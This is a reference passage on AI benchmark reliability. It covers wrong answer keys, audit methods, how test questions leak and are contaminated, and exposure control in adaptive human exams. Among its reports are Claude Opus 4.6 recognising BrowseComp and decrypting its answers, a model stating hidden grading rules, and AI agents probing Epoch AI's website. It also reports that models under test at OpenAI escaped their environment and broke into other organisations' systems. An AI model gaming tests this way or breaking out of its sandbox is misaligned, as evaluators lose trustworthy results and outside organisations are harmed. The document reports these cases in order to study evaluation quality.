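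The highest figures come from physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. On three sets drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed the failure to a fault in the question, the answer or the grading in 148 of 152 cases. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the audit cut the set from 202 questions to 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing questions could explain the whole rise, since 47.3% of 202 is about 95 correct answers, and 95 is 82% of 116. The higher score is fair if the discarded questions were faulty, but the auditors checked only failures, so any question where the model had matched a wrong reference answer stayed in.

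In an MMLU study released in December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for errors in the answer key by giving 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that all 12 models agreed on an answer other than the key's in 69 cases. The key was wrong in 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and GDP. The key's answer was that both fall, while the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

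| Test | Items examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | the whole set of 350 | 42% corrected or removed |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Zhai and colleagues) | all 2,500 public items | 46% repaired, 28% unresolved |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 public tasks, after automated screening | about 30% broken |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59% faulty |
| MMLU | 69 items where 12 models rejected the key | 91% wrong keys |
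| Three physics sets (Ansari and colleagues) | 152 items that GPT-5.6 Sol failed | 97% faulty items or grading |

The last three percentages are so high because of how the auditors chose the items. Let f be the share of a test's items that are faulty, and suppose a model gets no credit on those. Let p be the share of the sound items that it answers correctly. Faulty items then make up

f / [f + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

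of everything the model misses. With f at 10%, that is 12% of the misses for a weak model with p at 20%, 53% for a model at 90%, and 92% for a model at 99%. An audit of a strong model's failures can therefore find mostly faulty items in a test that is 90% sound.

### Checks on an item, and what they miss

The most direct check is for a second specialist to solve the item without seeing the answer key. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models make choices that suit a given character, used three such experts on 176 items. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 items, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert then compared the keyed answers with the alternatives and upheld all 19. These decisions may be correct, but an adjudicator who knows which answer is official has a reason to favour it. Independent solving also misses any error that the writer and the solver share,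 for example because they learned the same mistaken rule in training.

When the solver and the answer key disagree, the writer can revise the question. For a test on condensed matter physics, Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 of 50 questions, typically by adding a missing condition or stating a convention, and discarded one. Zhai and colleagues had two teams propose repairs separately before a third group chose between them. Repairing a question takes less work than replacing it, but the added condition can point to the solution and make the question easier. A confident writer can also persuade a reviewer to drop a valid objection. Someone who took no part in the dispute therefore needs to solve the revised version.

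Another check hides the question to test whether a model can find the answer from the wording of the options alone. In the food-dye item described earlier, the model would see only the four statements and have to pick the correct ones, which a blind guess does about 7% of the time. If a model keeps choosing the correct pair, A and C, perhaps because they sound more careful than the others, the wording gives the answer away and the writer has to make the false statements more convincing. A model that has memorised the item would also succeed, so the check can't distinguish a giveaway from a leak. It also tends to miss wrong keys, because a model is unlikely to guess the wrong answer that the writer marked as right.

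A free-response question has no answer options to hide, but a model might still guess or look up the answer. FrontierMath's reviewers aimed for answers that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing, usually large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Phan and colleagues compared models' answers with and without web search to find questions whose answers could be found online.

The rubrics for free-response items also need testing. Several graders mark the same batch of good and bad answers, and the evaluator looks for cases where they disagree or where the rubric forces a wrong mark. For example, the dye rubric requires a response to mention that too little light reaches the detector. A strict grader would fail a chemist who wrote that the reading is beyond the instrument's linear range, even though that chemist understood the problem. Automatic graders make cruder mistakes.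 In one physics set, the grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

OpenAI's coding audits show that a rubric can be too strict or too lenient. In SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required details the task never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. Another 18.8% had tests for extra features that the description left out. SWE-Bench Pro also had tests that checked too little and let incomplete work pass, a fault engineers identified in 9.4% of the set. Leading models passed 80.3% of its tasks, although only about 70% are sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. A rubric trial catches such faults only if the trial answers happen to expose them, and new models often word their answers in ways nobody tried.

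Evaluators can use strong models to help find faults, by flagging items on which the models agree with one another but not with the key. This takes little extra work, because the evaluator already has the answers from earlier test runs. In the MMLU study, the key was wrong in every flagged case that the researchers could settle. But an earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the same questions, and the 12 models had agreed on a different answer from the key in only 34 of those cases. The method would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

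A flagged item still needs a human verdict, because models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, against about 26% by chance. Discussion increased shared errors in one experiment in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), where models gave a unanimous wrong answer to 14.6% of medical questions before consulting each other and 25.9% afterwards. Evaluators using agreement as a warning should therefore collect the answers separately.

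### How wrong keys affect a safety threshold

Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that scores at least 85% on a set of hazardous-knowledge questions. A model that truly knows 90% of the answers should trigger them. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, the model scores about 81% and is released without the safeguards. With true ability p and threshold T, the model falls short whenever the share of wrong keys exceeds

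1 − T/p,

which is 5.6% in this example. Six wrong keys in a hundred are enough.

Running the test again does not correct the score, because the same answer keys are wrong every time. Adding more questions of the same quality narrows the margin of error, but the score is still nine points too low.

The developer could instead correct the score by dividing it by 1 − f, which turns 81% back into 90%, but this requires knowing f. If reviewers check 50 randomly chosen items and find five wrong keys, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The corrected score then ranges from 84%, just under the threshold, to more than 100%. An audit of that size would show that the test has a problem, but not whether the model is above or below the threshold.

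The loss is smaller when a question is ambiguous rather than wrong, because the model will sometimes choose the answer the writer intended. If a tenth of the questions are ambiguous and the model is marked right on half of the ambiguous ones it understands, a true score of 90% becomes 85.5%, which barely clears the threshold. Ambiguity may also be more common than wrong answer keys. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audited medical questions on which leading models disagreed, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, confirmed problems with 60 of 445. Of those 60, only four had wrong keys and two had outdated ones, while 15 had an equally good alternative answer and 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

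Comparisons between models are much less sensitive to faulty answer keys. The models kept similar rankings on the corrected FrontierMath. When the medical auditors removed every question they had flagged, scores rose by two or three points, and the ranking changed only for one pair of models that had been tied. Faulty keys therefore do more harm to a rule with a fixed threshold than to a comparative rule like Reflection AI's, though they still shrink the measured gap between a stronger and a weaker model.

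### When most specialists miss the item

When most qualified people get an item wrong, that is weaker evidence of a fault on a test of rare expertise than on an ordinary exam, because the evaluator may have wanted items that hard. Specialists averaged 22.1% on the virology test, and at that rate three of them will all miss a sound item about 47% of the time. Suppose that 10% of the answer keys are wrong and that a specialist agrees with a wrong key 5% of the time. The chance that an item's key is wrong then rises from 10% to only 17% after three misses, and to about 45% after ten, by which point the evaluator has paid for ten attempts.

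If the specialists give ten different wrong answers, the question is probably hard or unclear. If eight of them independently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key needs checking, though they could all have fallen into a trap that the writer set on purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly. The researchers found two wrong keys. The other questions were hard, relied on an image or referred to another question that the model had not seen.

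Checking answers against published research, as FutureHouse did, works least well for the questions SecureBio values most, because their answers are hard to find in the literature. Laboratories may also differ in what works for them, so a reviewer could in good faith mark an answer as wrong when it is right for the writer's laboratory.

As models overtake specialists, a model's objection to an answer key carries more weight than another virologist's, but the evaluator no longer has an obvious person to settle the dispute. Agreement among models is also a less reliable guide on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each of many medical questions. The unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a standard set, and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, which is written to test experts. Those figures treat the published keys as correct, so some of the "wrong"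 answers may be right, but probably not most. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspect items from GPQA, the graduate-level science test. There was independent evidence that one had a wrong key, and another was ambiguous.

Evaluators can still make the referee's job easier. Checking an argument usually takes less skill than producing one, so a specialist who could not have answered the question may be able to judge two competing explanations, as long as nobody reveals which one supports the answer key. The medical audit similarly hid the other models' answers from its auditor, although clinicians have not yet confirmed its verdicts. Giving models new evidence also works better than asking them to doubt an answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving them documents that contradicted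 the answer overturned 14 to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones.

Some disputes will remain, and it is better to report a range of scores than to discard every disputed item, which would remove many of the hardest ones. If a model gets 81 of 100 items right and reviewers can't settle nine of the 19 it missed, its score lies between 81% and 90%. Missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm, so a developer deciding on safeguards should use the higher figure.

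### Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find mistakes

FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam without permission because the questions and answers were public, as were those of MMLU. Scale AI also offered a bounty for reports of significant errors in the exam. By contrast, only people the owner admits can check a secret test. If each qualified reader independently has a 20% chance of noticing a fault, three readers will miss about half of the faults, while thirty will miss almost none. In practice, readers tend to overlook the same things, as the three engineers who approved each task in SWE-bench Verified did.

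FrontierMath still had errors a year and a half after the first announcement, and some were found only because models became good enough to expose them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two cases from January 2026, both in secret problems. In one, the grader had rejected correct answers from five models or model settings. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI also corrected one of its few public problems, which several models had been answering correctly as written.

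The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3% on the 70 challenges in CritPt, a research-level physics test. Ansari and colleagues could not see the official solutions, so their physicists worked out their own for 56 of the challenges. Against those solutions, and with the original wording unchanged, the model scored 82.6%. The other 14 challenges can't explain the gap, because even if the model had failed them all, the official grading would give it only 40% on the 56. Without access to the official solutions, nobody can tell whether many official answers or the grading are wrong, or whether Ansari and colleagues accepted answers that they should have rejected.

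Fewer people can check hazardous questions for errors, because the questions can't be published and export controls may rule out foreign specialists. An evaluator can run a downloadable model on its own computers to flag answers in the key that may be wrong, without sending the questions to a company. It can also bring in outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rate they find. The reviewers need to be independent of the writers. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, the consortium that wrote the questions also audited them, and some reviewers may have known who wrote which question.

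Such an audit needs a fairly large sample to be reassuring. If outside reviewers check 30 randomly chosen items and find no faults, up to 10% of the answer keys could still be wrong. To lower that limit to 5%, they would have to check about 60 items and again find no faults. That is more than half of a set the size of SecureBio's pathogen test.

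## How do held-out questions leak?

Anyone who handles a held-out question between its first draft and its retirement can copy it, including the people who check it. These people see anywhere from a handful of questions to the whole test.

| Stage | Who can copy the item | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | the writer | a few items, with answers and reasoning |
| Recruitment and payment | the contracting platform | whatever writers submit through it |
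| Review and human baseline | reviewers, editors and paid test takers | batches of items, often with answers |
| Storage | the evaluator's staff, cloud and software providers | the whole set and its answer key |
| Testing | the developer, or another company that runs the model | every question and the model's responses |
| Publication | any reader | the example items, usually with answers |
| Retirement | all of the above | whatever copies they kept |

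With this many copies, a leak can become likely even if each holder is careful. Suppose, for example, that 20 people and companies hold a test and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak is then 33% in the first year and 70% over three years.

### Writers, reviewers and the companies that hire them

An item's writer knows the answer, and no security measure can change that. Writers can leak an item unintentionally by asking a chatbot to polish the wording, emailing a draft to a colleague or explaining the trick behind it in a later paper. The effect on a test score is usually small because each person writes few items. The virology test's 322 items came from 68 people, an average of fewer than five each. If all of a typical writer's items leaked and a model memorised them, a true score of 50% would rise by less than one point. Reviewers and editors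 see more items, so a careless or dishonest one can do more damage.

A reviewer with access to a question bank could copy it. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that one expert-data company has sued another over similar alleged copying. Scale AI alleges that a former executive downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor, the executive's new employer.

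A contracting platform can expose several clients' material at once. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes thousands of pages across 85 documents, including training data, project materials and internal instructions. Some of the files could also be edited, so a stranger could have changed, as well as copied, any test questions or answer keys they contained.

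Mercor suffered a breach in 2026 through LiteLLM, a widely used third-party, open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that hackers planted malicious code in the library that collected passwords and access keys. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the breach, but in early April nobody had confirmed reports that the thieves also took customers' datasets.

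Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Three months later, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost its Meta work because of the breach. An evaluator can face the same risk without hiring Mercor, since it may use the same kind of library to send questions to models.

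### Storage, testing and publication

An evaluator usually stores the complete question set with its answer key, so a single breach could ruin the whole test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole an access key for public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed METR's internet-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case. AI agents in another organisation's evaluation also probed Epoch AI's website that October without reaching private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

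Questions can also leak through software suppliers. SecurityWeek reported that a 2026 breach at Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI applications, may have exposed the keys its customers use to reach AI providers. Losing keys is less serious than losing questions, but a supplier that also stores its customers' test runs may hold both.

Testing a model through its developer's own service can also leak questions, because the developer receives every question in full and may log them all. The evaluator normally keeps the answer key, but the developer could pay experts to solve the logged questions or have a stronger model solve them. If the evaluator also uses the developer's model as an automatic grader, the developer receives the rubrics too. An outsider would struggle to prove that a developer had trained on logged questions, because developers rarely publish their logs or training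 data.

Companies that run other developers' models also store what users send. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* describes a case from the summer of 2026. An AI coding agent had placed an access credential in a public code repository, and an outsider used it to download samples of requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. If anyone tested one of those models through Together AI that June or July, their test questions could have been among the samples.

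Evaluators often publish a few example questions so that readers can judge what a test measures, and readers may then repeat those examples elsewhere. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) lists academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues (public discussions of software) among the ways that test answers reach the web.

The best-documented damage is to tests whose owners published all the questions. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, partly because of faulty tasks and partly because of contamination, which it described in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Publishing retired questions does similar damage if the replacements resemble them, since models can learn the style of the new questions from the old ones.

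### Five types of contamination

A question can also lose its value while every copy stays secret. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) divide contamination into five types by what information reaches the model and which precaution fails to stop it. They argue that keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. The food-dye question from the start of this reference can illustrate all five types.

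In direct contamination, the item itself enters the training data, whether word for word, reworded or translated. Keeping the dye question private prevents this, but only as long as none of the people and companies in the table lets a copy out of the evaluator's control.

Derivative contamination comes from the writer's source material. If the writer based the dye question on a published troubleshooting guide, a model trained on the guide can repeat its explanation without having seen the question. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test that is contaminated from the start because it was built from published case reports. SecureBio reduces this problem by preferring knowledge that is not in the literature.

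Temporal contamination happens when the answer to a question becomes public after someone writes the question. Suppose a question asks how a newly made dye would behave in an experiment that nobody has run. Once someone publishes the result, models trained later can recall it instead of predicting it. Donoughe's proposal to test models on unperformed experiments has this weakness, so each question would work only for models trained before the result was published.

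In distributional contamination, the training data contains so many similar questions that the model can answer by following a familiar pattern. A model that has seen hundreds of questions about light readings that level off may choose "dilute the sample" without working out why. Even if the dye question is new and secret, the model will still recognise its type. Evaluators can look for this by changing details that should not affect the difficulty, such as names and numbers.

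*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on versions that had altered requirements or starting code. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the originals and 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops suggest that the models relied partly on familiarity. However, the models may have seen the original tasks themselves, which would be direct contamination, or the changes may have made some tasks harder.

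Acquired contamination happens during the test. The model might find the dye question's answer on a website, or in a file the evaluator left in a folder the model can open. The second kind of leak can happen even if the answer never leaves the evaluator's computers. Some programming tests have had this fault because the project's saved history included the official bug fix. The risk depends on the tools and files available in each run, so the owner of a question set can't rule it out for everyone who uses the set.

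Whether the middle three types make a safety test misleading depends on what its score is meant to show. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only if it lets the model succeed without the claimed ability. Having learned a hazardous fact from a paper doesn't matter if the test is of whether the model can tell a novice that fact, but it matters a great deal if the score is meant to show that the model can diagnose a problem nobody has described before. Direct contamination is misleading in both cases, because each item stands for a larger body of knowledge and a model that has memorised the item may know none of the rest.

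Published test results rarely address these distinctions. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine one evaluation from each of a set of documents, including reports that accompany new models. Of the 38 documents counted, about 5% properly described a control against direct contamination, none did so for derivative contamination, and none covered all five types. These percentages are rough because the coders often disagreed, particularly about when acquired contamination was possible.

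### Test questions in training data

The clearest recent measurements of direct contamination come from public tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports tests of four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Researchers gave each model several solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models produced other questions from the same test, with the official answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced a spelling mistake in one of the programming problems.

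The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the official answer all matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 tests, marking every leaked item wrong.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% leaked | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
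| OpenBookQA (school science) | none | none | none | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA, main set (graduate science) | none | none | none | 34.6% |
| Average score as measured | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. If the count caught every leak, ERNIE's score without them would be between 68.55 and 85.17. But the method can miss leaks, since a model may have trained on a question without reciting it, and the researchers did not count reworded copies. A result of "none" is therefore weaker evidence than a result of 85%.

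The same researchers found signs that a model knew grading rules missing from its instructions. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro named the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks, although the task never mentions them. Standard choral ranges are widely known, so the model could have guessed these. But it stated hidden rules while working on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, and a more capable model may also be better at guessing what a grader checks.

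The results show how much test material can end up in a developer's training data once questions are public, and how much this varies between developers. They can't show how often private sets leak, because all 20 of the base-model tests are public.

Test questions can enter training data by accident, as a case from July 2026 shows. A German research consortium had released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains that part of the model's training data consisted of reworded practice questions from 25 standard tests. GPQA has no practice questions, but its test questions are in a single file labelled "train" by default. The consortium's software chose files by label, so it took in the real test questions, and reworded versions entered the training data in English and machine-translated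 German.

The developers did not notice the leak because the model's progress looked normal. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% during the later part of training. Over the same period, its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points and its score on the science part of MMLU rose by nine points. Nobody knows how much of the 11-point gain on GPQA came from the leaked questions.

People outside the project discovered the problem by reading the consortium's published training data. The consortium disclosed it on 24 July, less than two weeks after releasing the model (The Decoder, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, 2026). It removed GPQA from its results and found that the same mistake had affected three other tests, none of which it had used to evaluate the model. Outsiders can't make this kind of discovery if a developer keeps its training data secret,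 as most leading companies do.

The consortium now checks each data source against a list of files approved for training and searches the final training data for word sequences shared with its tests. The approved list is probably the more important check, because the search can miss reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.

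### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can look up the answer to a question it never trained on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens on six public sets of medical questions. Most of their results concern Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web repeatedly before it answers. They distinguished three levels of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include a page that hosts or names the test. In the next, the agent opens a page with the question or its source text but no answer. In the most serious, the page contains both the question and the answer.

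The agent found both question and answer for about 24% of MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation websites have copied widely, but for only about 1% of the newer MedXpertQA. When it found an answer, it was right more than 95% of the time.

The effect on the total score was fairly small. The agent still got about 86.5% right on the MedMCQA questions where it opened no page containing the question or its answer. An advantage of roughly ten points on a quarter of the questions adds two or three points to the total. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% across the sets. Turning on web search raised the agent's MedMCQA score by 15 points, so most of that gain apparently came from legitimate research. These estimates assume the leaked questions were about as hard as the others.

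Other agents may find far more answers. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another medical set, while Tongyi DeepResearch did so for fewer than 3% of that set. A low rate for one agent is therefore weak evidence that a test is safe to run with web access.

Models can't use this shortcut on a held-out question that has never appeared online, but web access can still expose the question. An agent may copy it into a search engine, which gives the search company the text. Encrypting answers before publishing them doesn't always protect them. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and Anthropic found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into other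 organisations' systems.

### Two kinds of harm

A leaked item can spoil a measurement if it reaches a model, and a hazardous one can also inform someone who wants to cause harm. The damage to the measurement depends mainly on how much of the test has leaked, and the evaluator can repair it by paying for new items. Replacing five would cost about $11,000 at the price in the earlier worked example.

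The danger of misuse depends on what the item contains, and even one checked answer could help an attacker. Retiring the item does not withdraw that information. An item that has become too easy for AI models can still be useful to an attacker, so its owner has to protect it for as long as the information is dangerous.

The two harms also come from different leaks. Questions recorded in a developer's server log mainly threaten the measurement, because the developer could train models on them and its staff are unlikely to be planning an attack. If an extortion group posts a stolen question bank online, attackers can read it the same day, but the scores of models without web access change only after developers train on the files. Replacing hazardous questions with harmless proxies reduces the danger of misuse but doesn't protect the measurement, because a model can memorise the proxies just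 as easily.

Both harms can happen together if a hazardous item and its answer enter a model's training data. The model's score then overstates its wider ability, but the model may have learned a hazardous fact it can pass on to users. Dropping the item from the test would make the score more accurate without making the model safer.

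## How do high-stakes exams limit the exposure of their questions?

Everyone who takes an admissions or licensing exam sees live questions and can remember some of them afterwards. Hundreds of thousands of people may take the same exam in a year, and many of them know someone who will take it later. Testing organisations can't stop this exposure, so they limit how many people see each question, replace questions that too many people have seen, and monitor answers for signs of a leak.

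On a traditional paper exam, everyone at a sitting answers the same form, so the organisation controls exposure by deciding when to reuse the form and how often one person may retake the exam. Computerised adaptive tests need other strategies, as Stocking (1993) explains in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm*, a report for the Educational Testing Service (ETS). These tests choose each item based on the taker's earlier answers, and they may run almost every day from one large, expensive pool of items. The organisation therefore has to control the exposure of each item separately.

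### The life of an exam item

After specialists write and review an item, the organisation tries it on real test takers without counting it in their scores. Wise and Kingsbury (2000), in *Practical Issues in Developing and Maintaining a Computerized Adaptive Testing Program*, favour scattering trial items through the live exam so that people answer them in the same frame of mind as the scored items.

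The organisation then uses the trial responses to calibrate the item, which means estimating its difficulty, b, and discrimination, a, in the response formula given at the start of this reference. Wise and Kingsbury recommend estimating each person's ability from the scored items and treating it as known, so that only a and b remain to be estimated. If average ability is 0 and half of the people with average ability answer a new item correctly, its difficulty is 0. If 73% of the people one unit above average also answer it correctly, its discrimination is 1, and if 88% do, its discrimination is 2. Because the abilities come from the scored items, the new item is placed on the same scale, and people who answered different items can receive comparable scores.

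Calibration needs many responses. With 100 people at a given ability level, the measured success rate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, which is too wide to separate 73% from 88% reliably. With 1,000 people, the margin is about three points. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, warns that an exam with fewer than 100 takers a year may never have a usable adaptive bank. The trial also makes the item less secret, since all those people see it before it counts towards anyone's score.

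Time pressure can distort estimates of difficulty. People rush the last questions on a timed exam, so a trial item placed there looks harder than it is. Wise and Kingsbury point out that the error carries over to later years, because this year's items help calibrate next year's. They suggest varying the position of trial items and occasionally checking old items for drift.

Fixed-form exams often link their scores through anchor items, which appear on two forms. Leaks of these items do extra damage. If people taking the second form already know the anchor items, they look more able than the first group. The organisation then concludes that the rest of the second form was harder than it was, and raises everyone's scores to compensate.

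Calibrated items enter the bank, but the organisation can make only part of it, called a pool, available to the exam at a given time and rest the other items. An item goes in and out of live use until too many people have seen it or its statistics deteriorate. Wise and Kingsbury recommend comparing the success rates the model predicts at each ability level with the actual rates, and immediately removing any item that fits badly. They admit that organisations are tempted to keep mediocre items because items are "frightfully expensive to develop", but advise revising the item and trialling it again.

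### Why an adaptive test overuses its best items

An adaptive test usually starts by assuming that the taker has average ability. It gives an item, updates the estimate from the answer, picks the next item to suit the new estimate, and repeats until it has given a set number of items or the estimate is precise enough. The simplest rule is to pick the item with the most information at the current estimate, which is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer.

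Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. An item's information peaks at a²/4, where a is its discrimination, when the test taker has an even chance of answering correctly. The peak is 0.25 for an ordinary item with a discrimination of 1 and 1.00 for a high-discrimination item with a discrimination of 2, so at their peaks one high-discrimination item provides as much information as four ordinary ones. The high-discrimination item also provides more information than a perfectly matched ordinary item for anyone whose ability is within 1.3 units of its difficulty. If abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a high-discrimination item of average difficulty provides more information than any ordinary item for about four in five test takers.

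The computer chooses sensibly for each person but ends up giving everyone nearly the same items. In a simulation that Han describes, tests of 20 items drawn from a pool of 400 left more than half the pool unused. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, report a similar simulation with 360 mathematics items from the ACT, an American college admissions exam. About 61% of the items appeared in none of the 7,000 simulated tests, and at least one appeared in all of them, because test-takers who start with the same estimated ability get the same first item.

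If each test has k items and the pool has n, the average exposure rate is k/n however the computer chooses the items. Giving each person 30 items from a pool of 300, for example, produces an average of 10%. Exposure controls can only make the rates more even, because every person who doesn't see a popular item has to see another one instead.

In 1994, ETS learned that a few people could collect most of the questions in a small pool. Kaplan, a test-preparation company, had sent employees to take the computerised Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use for admissions. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reports that 20 employees each took the exam once, and within a few weeks they had gathered 70 to 80% of its questions from memory. The paper GRE ran four times a year with different questions each time, while the computerised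 version ran almost every day without a complete change of questions. About a quarter of the year's 420,000 takers used the computerised version.

Kaplan sold preparation courses, and ETS's president, Nancy Cole, observed that coaching companies had a commercial reason to want computerised exams to disappear. But *ETS and Test Cheating*, by the advocacy group FairTest, cites a later deposition in which Cole conceded that one or two people with good memories could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage. FairTest also reports that Kaplan showed ETS portions of 200 questions. If those were 70 to 80% of the questions in use, the total was only about 250 to 290.

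ETS halted the computerised GRE for the last week of December to show each question to a smaller share of takers. *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1995) reports that ETS also planned more question pools and hundreds of extra questions. ETS sued Kaplan for copyright infringement, and Kaplan settled in 1998 for $150,000 and promised not to copy the questions again. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that the judge nevertheless found Kaplan had proved its point that some questions came up often enough to make cheating possible.

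### Controlling how often each item appears

One simple remedy is to choose at random among the few best items. Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, describes the earliest known version, from 1983. The computer picks the first item at random from the best five, the second from the best four, and so on. From the fifth item onwards, it always gives the best one available. People no longer all start with the same item, but the most informative items are still used often in the rest of the test. Other versions choose at random at every step, which Han found reduced the highest exposure rates only slightly.

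The Sympson–Hetter method, from 1985, sets a maximum exposure rate. It treats selecting an item and showing it as separate events:

P(shown) = P(selected) × P(shown, if selected).

Suppose the computer would select an item for 60% of test takers, but the organisation wants no more than 20% to see it. The item then needs a one-in-three chance of being shown each time the computer selects it. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and shows the item if the number is below 0.33. Otherwise, it sets the item aside for that person and repeats the process with the next best item, using that item's own probability.

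The organisation has to find these probabilities by repeated simulation, because holding back one item makes the computer select others more often, which may push those over the limit. It simulates thousands of tests, adjusts the probabilities and simulates again until every item stays below the limit. If even one item in the pool changes, it has to repeat the process.

A cap on an item's overall exposure rate can still leave it badly overexposed among people of similar ability. Kelly cites a simulation in which a very hard item had an exposure rate of 20% overall but nearly 100% among the most able takers. Applicants to the same selective programme may well be close in ability and know one another, so they could pass on the items their friends will see. Later methods therefore set a separate cap for each ability level, and Kelly reports that ETS was using one such method for the GRE by 1999.

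Under stratification, the organisation sorts the pool by discrimination and saves the most discriminating items for the end of the test. In Han's example, a nine-item test draws on 90 items in three groups of 30. The first three items come from the group with the lowest discrimination, the next three from the middle group and the last three from the highest. Within each group, the computer picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. Starting with less discriminating items does little harm, because the early estimate is too rough to target a highly discriminating item well. In Han's simulation, no item exceeded 20% exposure under this method, even without a cap.

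Because sharp items tend to be harder, the last group in a stratified pool may not have enough easy ones unless the organisation balances each group by difficulty. Stratification also requires a fixed test length. If the pool is small and the content plan is detailed, each group may have very few suitable items.

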